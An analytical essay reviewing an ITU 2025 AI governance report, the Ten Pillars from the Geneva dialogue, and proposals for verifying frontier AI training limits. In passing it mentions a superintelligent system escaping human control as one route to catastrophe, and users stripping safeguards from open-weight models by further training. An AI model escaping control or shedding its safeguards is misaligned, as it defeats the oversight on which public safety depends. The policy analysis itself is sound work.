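A safety case covers a system in a particular setting, but a developer that publishes its model's weights no longer controls that setting. ITU notes that "open" can mean several things. Meta and Mistral have released weights under restrictive licences, while EleutherAI and BigScience have also published code and sometimes training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and the Indian programme AI4Bharat also release weights. Outsiders can run and modify all of these models on their own computers.

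Supporters say releasing a model's weights lets researchers audit models and reproduce results, and lets people in poorer countries build on technology they couldn't afford to develop. ITU's examples are projects on African and other under-served languages, though it wrongly describes Cohere For AI, the research arm of a Canadian company, as Latin American. Critics worry about disinformation and bioterrorism. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that the risk differs from that of a closed model because nobody can recall the weights after release, and users can remove the built-in safeguards by training the model further.

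One compromise that ITU reports is to restrict models above some level of capability and leave smaller ones open. This is sensible, but it may not delay the spread of new capabilities for long. The November 2025 update put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so a capability that only a few companies control today could be freely available by next year unless the threshold stops its release. The UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, considers two techniques especially important for open weights, and both have to be used before the developer decides whether to release the model. Developers can leave dangerous material out of the training data, and auditors with full access can measure the risk.

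### Two routes to catastrophe

The white paper distinguishes two routes to existential catastrophe, following the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh. On the decisive route, an advanced AI system causes a sudden catastrophe, for example because a superintelligent system escapes human control. On the accumulative route, smaller disruptions build on one another and wear down society's resilience until it collapses. For example, years of worsening cyberattacks, fraud and distrust of the news could leave institutions too weak to manage a financial crisis. ITU adds that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others rank it with pandemics and nuclear war.

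The distinction between the decisive and accumulative routes matters for policy, although the white paper makes little use of it. Testing a model before release and limiting the size of training runs make most sense against the decisive route, where one system does the damage. On the accumulative route, the total harm could be catastrophic even if every system had a sound safety case. Governments would need to track incidents across the economy and keep essential services working when AI fails.

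### The argument for verification

According to the ITU, the parties to verification may be states or developers. They might want to confirm details of a training run, safety tests and mitigations, evaluation results, how people use the running system, and the scale and performance of the computing power behind it.

1. Frontier AI is becoming more powerful and more widespread, so it matters more whether developers and states keep their safety promises.
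2. Geopolitical rivalry and commercial secrecy make it hard for them to take each other's word.
3. Verification gives them independent confirmation.
4. That confirmation builds confidence and helps shared norms to emerge.
5. Verification was central to arms control and climate agreements, so it will be essential for turning voluntary AI principles into credible joint action.

The first two steps are convincing. The companies that fell short of their Seoul commitments show why a promise alone isn't enough. Most of the difficulty lies in the third step, because a check has to reveal enough to convince a rival without revealing the secrets that made the rival suspicious. The fourth holds only if the parties mostly comply, since an inspection that uncovers cheating will reduce confidence even though it worked.

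The analogy in the fifth step draws on two very different systems. Under New START, the nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia, each side could make up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Under the Paris Agreement, countries set their own climate targets and report their own emissions, experts review the reports, and nobody penalises a country for missing its target. The white paper doesn't specify which of these AI verification should resemble. Both also show how much verification depends on politics. Russia suspended its participation in New START in 2023, and careful accounting of emissions hasn't made countries cut them fast enough. The analogy shows at most that a serious agreement will need verification, not that verification of AI is feasible.

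The ITU makes this case in about a page and describes no method. Its only source is a six-page brief, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Trager, whose team wrote the white paper, took part in the expert roundtable behind the brief, so the brief isn't a fully independent source either.

The summit session on the subject, which Trager moderated on 10 July, added less detail than its title suggests. Digital Watch's *Can we test for trust?* (2025) transcribes the half-hour panel, most of which concerned how to test AI. Boulbaba Ben Amor, of the Abu Dhabi company Inception, wanted testers to examine finished products as well as the models inside them. Kaspersen, who had worked on arms control, warned that a system can pass formal checks and still fail in real conditions. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville called the science of aligning and controlling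 AI "mostly non-existent", and said that finding and fixing two bugs doesn't prove there isn't a third. The box of quotations beside the panel's photograph in the ITU's report contains two remarks, both by Kaspersen, and omits Yampolskiy's much bleaker view.

### How an outsider could check

Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes testing from verification. A developer testing its own model controls the system and can query it freely. An outside verifier faces the same technical difficulties, but someone else runs the system and may be trying to deceive the verifier.

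The UN brief covers four methods of verification. Auditors can visit a company and inspect its records and models. Software can create an audit trail that is hard to falsify. Hardware can report what the chips have done. Laws can protect employees who reveal that their company's claims are false. The Board admits that researchers can't yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove much to another party, so it puts most of its hope in tracking computing power. Training a frontier model takes many chips, which are physical objects kept in large buildings, and TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Chips are therefore easier to track than data or algorithms, which anyone can copy.

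In the simplest proposal, a developer would notify its government or an international body before a large training run, and the company renting out the computing power would check that it had done so before switching on the chips. More demanding designs include tamper-detecting power meters, chips that can provide evidence of the computation they performed, and neutral data centres that rival states build and guard together. The most optimistic experts think the hardware could reach production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think this is impossible.

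Audits need less new technology. *Frontier AI auditing* proposes giving third-party auditors secure access to non-public information and grading each audit by how much confidence it justifies. This could work well between a company and its own government, but it is less likely to work between the US and Chinese governments, because neither would readily let the other's auditors into its leading laboratories.

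### An illustration: checking a limit on training

Suppose, purely as an illustration, that two states agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model. President Biden's order of 2023 used the same number as a threshold for reporting, but this would be a hard limit. The size of a run is:

total operations = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

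Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that the run achieves. If each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second and utilisation is 40%, 10,000 chips would reach the limit in about 289 days, and 100,000 chips in about 29 days. An inspector who knows the type of chip therefore still needs to know the number of chips, their utilisation and how long they ran.

The number of chips is the easiest figure to check, using sales records and a site visit. Utilisation is harder, and small errors matter. A developer that declares a 25-day run on 100,000 chips at 40% utilisation is reporting 8.6 × 10^25 operations, which is within the limit. If the chips actually ran at 50%, the total was 1.08 × 10^26 and the developer broke the agreement. A power meter would help the inspector estimate utilisation, but the Board notes that such devices can't show what the chips were computing. The developer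 could therefore claim that the chips spent half of those days answering customers' questions.

The agreement would also have to specify how to count an operation, since many chips run about twice as fast when they use less precise numbers. The developer might also do only part of the training at the declared site and the rest on rented chips in a country that hadn't signed. The inspector could then measure the computation at the site correctly but underestimate the total used to train the model.

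## The Geneva dialogue, its Ten Pillars and the report's reception

The ITU organised the AI Governance Dialogue on 10 July 2025 as a day of speeches, panels and workshops, with a two-hour lunch for invited guests. Participants did not come to negotiate a limit on training or a right to inspect data centres. The event's main product was the co-chairs' summary, the Ten Pillars.

### Who took part

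The co-chairs were Majed Al Mesmar, who heads the telecommunications and digital government regulator of the United Arab Emirates, and Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, who had led the Paris summit that February. Bouverot couldn't attend in the morning, so Al Mesmar opened the meeting alone. According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Opening address of the co-chairs of the AI Governance Dialogue* (2025), he said he and Bouverot would report back with "a summary of concrete recommendations".

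Tomas Lamanauskas, the ITU's deputy head, told the audience that over 9,000 people were in the building that day, 76% of them from developing countries, including more than 100 ministers and regulators. The ITU puts attendance at more than 10,000. Both figures cover the whole summit, and many attendees had come for robots or health apps, so the figures are weak evidence of who took part in the governance discussion.

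The lunch may well have shaped the summary more than the public sessions did, since Lamanauskas said its guests would "chart a path forward" for the organisers to present at the end of the day. ITU counts 200 invited guests, and Lamanauskas expected 220. The speakers included the President of Estonia, the UN's technology envoy and a minister from Singapore. The 76% figure doesn't apply to this smaller group.

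### Where the speakers differed

ITU organizes its account by themes such as geopolitics, trust and the concentration of power. It rarely records one speaker answering another, so readers have to piece the disagreements together.

Yoshua Bengio said that in January 2023 he realised AI was progressing much faster than he had expected, and that AI matching people across many cognitive abilities could be a few years away. ITU reports that he wanted such systems managed as a global public good rather than left to markets or geopolitical rivalry. He called for international norms and for technical safeguards such as "non-agentic" AI, meaning systems that don't pursue goals of their own.

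Shan Zhongde, China's vice minister of industry and information technology, also talked about AI as common property, but he meant open source, which he described as a shared platform that people everywhere own and that benefits China along with other countries. His position and Bengio's lead to quite different policies. Because nobody can recall published weights, managing the most advanced AI as a public good in Bengio's sense would probably require some body to decide which models are too dangerous to publish. Shan's view also suits China's industry, since Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models.

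ITU says American representatives warned of authoritarian governments using AI for surveillance and to manipulate information, and wanted to protect private innovation. China talked about inclusive development, open standards and digital infrastructure. So the two countries with the most advanced AI mostly talked about different subjects, and nothing in ITU's account suggests that either changed the other's mind.

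Udbhav Tiwari of Signal, the non-profit behind the encrypted messaging app, said that the model cards of all the prominent AI developers contained less information than they had three or four years earlier. A model card is a document, usually published with a new model, that describes how the developer built and tested it. Tiwari gave no figures in the remark ITU prints, but anyone could check his claim by comparing old cards with new ones. If Tiwari was right, developers were voluntarily disclosing less while their models grew more powerful.

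George Papandreou, a former prime minister of Greece, proposed a "fourth branch of government" in which citizens would debate laws with the help of AI. The citizens would need some way to know that the AI wasn't steering them, which is Tiwari's problem again.

### Regional views

African speakers said that their continent could be sidelined because it has little computing power and large models offer little support for most of its more than 2,000 languages. Lacina Koné, who heads Smart Africa, an alliance for digital development, argued that Africans had to train models in their own languages or they would be "writing in someone else's future". One suggestion was a single African digital market for AI, with shared data and computing services.

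In its section on Africa, ITU also describes the continent's growing population as a significant source of data for large technology companies, and recommends data rules that would attract partnerships with them. This could conflict with the aim of sovereignty. A government that trades its citizens' data for foreign data centres may get useful services in local languages but still depend on a company it can't control. ITU doesn't discuss what terms would prevent that dependence.

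Singapore's representatives described paying close attention to high-risk uses, in fields such as healthcare and finance, and regulating lightly elsewhere. The chapter also has sections on the EU and the Americas, and case studies of Estonia, Switzerland, Singapore and Saudi Arabia. All four countries are rich, which is an odd choice for a report that puts so much weight on including poorer ones.

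### What the Ten Pillars contain

The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) sets out ten points, which ITU reprinted word for word in the September report. The statement doesn't call them pillars. According to Digital Watch's *Closing remarks* (2025), Al Mesmar summed up the day in five points, beginning with the need to close global gaps in AI readiness, so the co-chairs expanded the list when they wrote it down.

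Four of the pillars are about who takes part and who benefits:

- **Pillar 2** is that governments, companies, academics, civil society, technical experts and international organisations should make policy together.
- **Pillar 4** is that inclusion means a say in shaping AI as well as access to it.
- **Pillar 5** is help for countries that lack the capacity to govern AI, including advice, training and money.
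- **Pillar 7** is attention to particular fields, such as health, farming and disaster relief, and to the people who work in them.

Pillars 1, 8 and 10 are about method. The co-chairs want to put principles into practice, develop standards, benchmarks and audits internationally, and make different countries' policies compatible. The remaining three concern AI systems and the resources they use. Pillar 3 covers transparency about how developers build and evaluate AI, Pillar 6 covers AI's use of energy and water, and Pillar 9 covers the governance of computing power and large models.

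The ten pillars don't contain the words "human rights" or "children", and they don't mention military AI. They also omit the white paper's most specific ideas, on AI agents, safe harbours for companies that keep logs, and safety cases. Pillar 8 mentions audits but doesn't specify who would audit whom.

### Would anyone have to do anything?

Al Mesmar had promised concrete recommendations. The co-chairs' summary has no legal force, so it is fair to judge it by whether it contains recommendations specific enough to follow.

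The pillars do badly on this test. They never use the word "must", and the subject of "should" is usually an abstraction such as "AI governance" or "governance frameworks". Pillar 2 is the only one in which the co-chairs name the people who should act, and their list includes practically everybody.

Three pillars don't contain the word "should": those on transparency, on computing power and models, and on compatible policies. The first two matter most to the companies building frontier AI. On transparency, the co-chairs write that understanding how AI systems are built "is important". On computing power and models, they write that access to computing power, risk assessments and accountability frameworks "ensure that powerful AI systems serve the public interest". This prediction is doubtful, because a company can assess a risk carefully and release the model anyway.

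Pillars 5 and 6 are the closest to concrete requests, because financial support for poorer countries and data centres' use of renewable power can both be measured. But the co-chairs specified no amount, date or donor, so a government that gave one small grant could say it had done its part.

The pillars could easily have been more specific. Tiwari's complaint could have become a recommendation that developers publish at least as much about each new model as they did about its predecessor. Pillar 9 could have included a proposal that developers notify a government before a very large training run. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes a more precise proposal related to Pillar 10, Costa Rica's suggestion of "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027. This could consist of shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident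 reports and tests in several languages, and anyone will be able to check in 2027 how much of it exists.

### The case for broad wording

The best defence of the pillars is that they keep rival states in the discussion. Chinese and American officials both spoke in Geneva, and a text on disclosing training runs or restricting open weights might have driven one of them away. The United Nations gives a similar reason for ending its own later Dialogue with a co-chairs' summary, saying that this lets every country take part on an equal footing without the constraints of a negotiation and lets shared understanding build from one meeting to the next.

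I would expect most governments to accept the pillars unchanged, but broad wording doesn't guarantee even that.

In February 2025 about 60 countries, including China, signed the Paris summit's statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the US and the UK declined. One of the British government's objections was that the text lacked practical clarity about global governance.

The defence also suits a negotiated text better than a co-chairs' summary. Nobody had to sign the pillars, so Al Mesmar and Bouverot could have recorded that some participants wanted mandatory disclosure and others opposed it. This would have embarrassed no government and would have given the next meeting a specific disagreement to work on. Bengio and Shan could both endorse all ten pillars as written without resolving any of their differences.

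The co-chairs end their statement by saying that its insights "represent the commitment of diverse stakeholders to translate dialogue into action". ITU omits this line where it prints the pillars, although Bogdan-Martin's foreword includes a version of it. Neither version names a stakeholder who made a commitment, so the line is best read as a hope.

### From the ITU to the United Nations

The ITU had offered the pillars to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly established through Resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution also set up a scientific panel to assess the evidence on AI. The panel's 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity. Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair it.

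The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, alongside that year's AI for Good summit. Over 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, and organisers had received 1,532 written submissions. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that in these submissions governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. Four of the ten pillars are about participation and capacity, so the pillars as a whole are closer to the governments' order of priorities.

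The pillars and the white paper don't appear in the UN's public account of the meeting, or in the four areas of agreement that the 2026 co-chairs identified, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. The ITU's own press release and its later article, *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, don't mention its 2025 report. When the United Nations lists what the Dialogue builds on, it names the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 agreement among member states, and the report of an earlier UN advisory body. It credits the ITU with technical standards and the summit.

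The executive summary of the preliminary report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) doesn't mention the pillars or the white paper either. It does use the white paper's phrase "evidence dilemma", but that phrase comes from the *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio also chaired, so the panel could easily have found it without the ITU.

The pillars may have influenced the 2026 meeting without being cited. The ITU and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, coordinated the meeting's secretariat, and staff who had worked on the pillars could have brought ideas with them. The overlap in content can't show whether they did, because most UN documents on AI call for capacity-building, cooperation among many kinds of participants and compatible approaches, as the co-chairs did in both years. Unlike the 2025 co-chairs, the 2026 co-chairs gave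 human rights and the protection of children an area of their own.

Pillar 1 shows that a general call may achieve little. A year after Al Mesmar and Bouverot urged a move from principles to practice, panellists at the UN meeting again stressed the need to move to implementation. The panel found dozens of governance instruments already in use around the world but said they rarely measure real-world effectiveness.

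Other participants wanted something firmer from the UN. The Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) asked for agreed "red lines", uses of AI that everyone would treat as unacceptable. The South Centre's *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026) called for commitments with financing and measurable progress. The meeting did bring some more specific initiatives, including a child safety pledge and a capacity-building network that the Secretary-General announced.

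### Press, criticism and a case of mistaken identity

The report received little public attention. Okonji's article in the Nigerian newspaper *ThisDay* is the clearest example of press coverage. IISD's *AI for Good Summit, WSIS+20 Event Build Towards Inclusive Digital Future* and the South African site IT-Online covered the July meeting and the co-chairs' summary, but not the report that followed. No detailed review of the report has come to light, nor has any sign that researchers cite it widely.

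Confusion about the report's contents can't have helped its reception. Oxford's two listings for it, an obvious place for researchers to look, describe the companion report on standards instead. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, whose researchers drafted the white paper, still had the wrong text on its page for ITU's report in September 2026. Anyone relying on that page would not have learned that the report has a chapter on AI agents.

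Okonji also presents the outcomes of the standards sessions as the report's subject, and may have worked from an announcement that covered several ITU publications. ITU's web page describes the report correctly, using words from Bogdan-Martin's foreword.

Critics have said more about UN meetings on AI in general. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) warned beforehand that the Global Dialogue must not shrink to "two days of scripted national statements". Chatham House concluded afterwards that the UN process can't bind the US or China, though it can help other countries make their rules and tests compatible. Linda Bonyo, who runs a digital law organisation in Nairobi, said that too much of the discussion happens in Geneva. None of these comments was about the ITU's report, but similar doubts apply to a one-day meeting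 with a less formal mandate in the same city.

### No sign of a 2026 edition

There was no sign of a second edition by early December 2026, although the report's title includes the word "annual". ITU ends the 2025 report by inviting readers to the next summit with the words "See you in 2026", but does not promise another edition.

The UN process may have removed much of the need for one. The General Assembly's Dialogue now produces its own co-chairs' summary, and the scientific panel's first comprehensive report, planned for 2027, will cover some of the same topics as the white paper. The next Dialogue will also be further from the ITU's summit. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists it for 3–4 May 2027 in New York, alongside a UN forum on science and technology.
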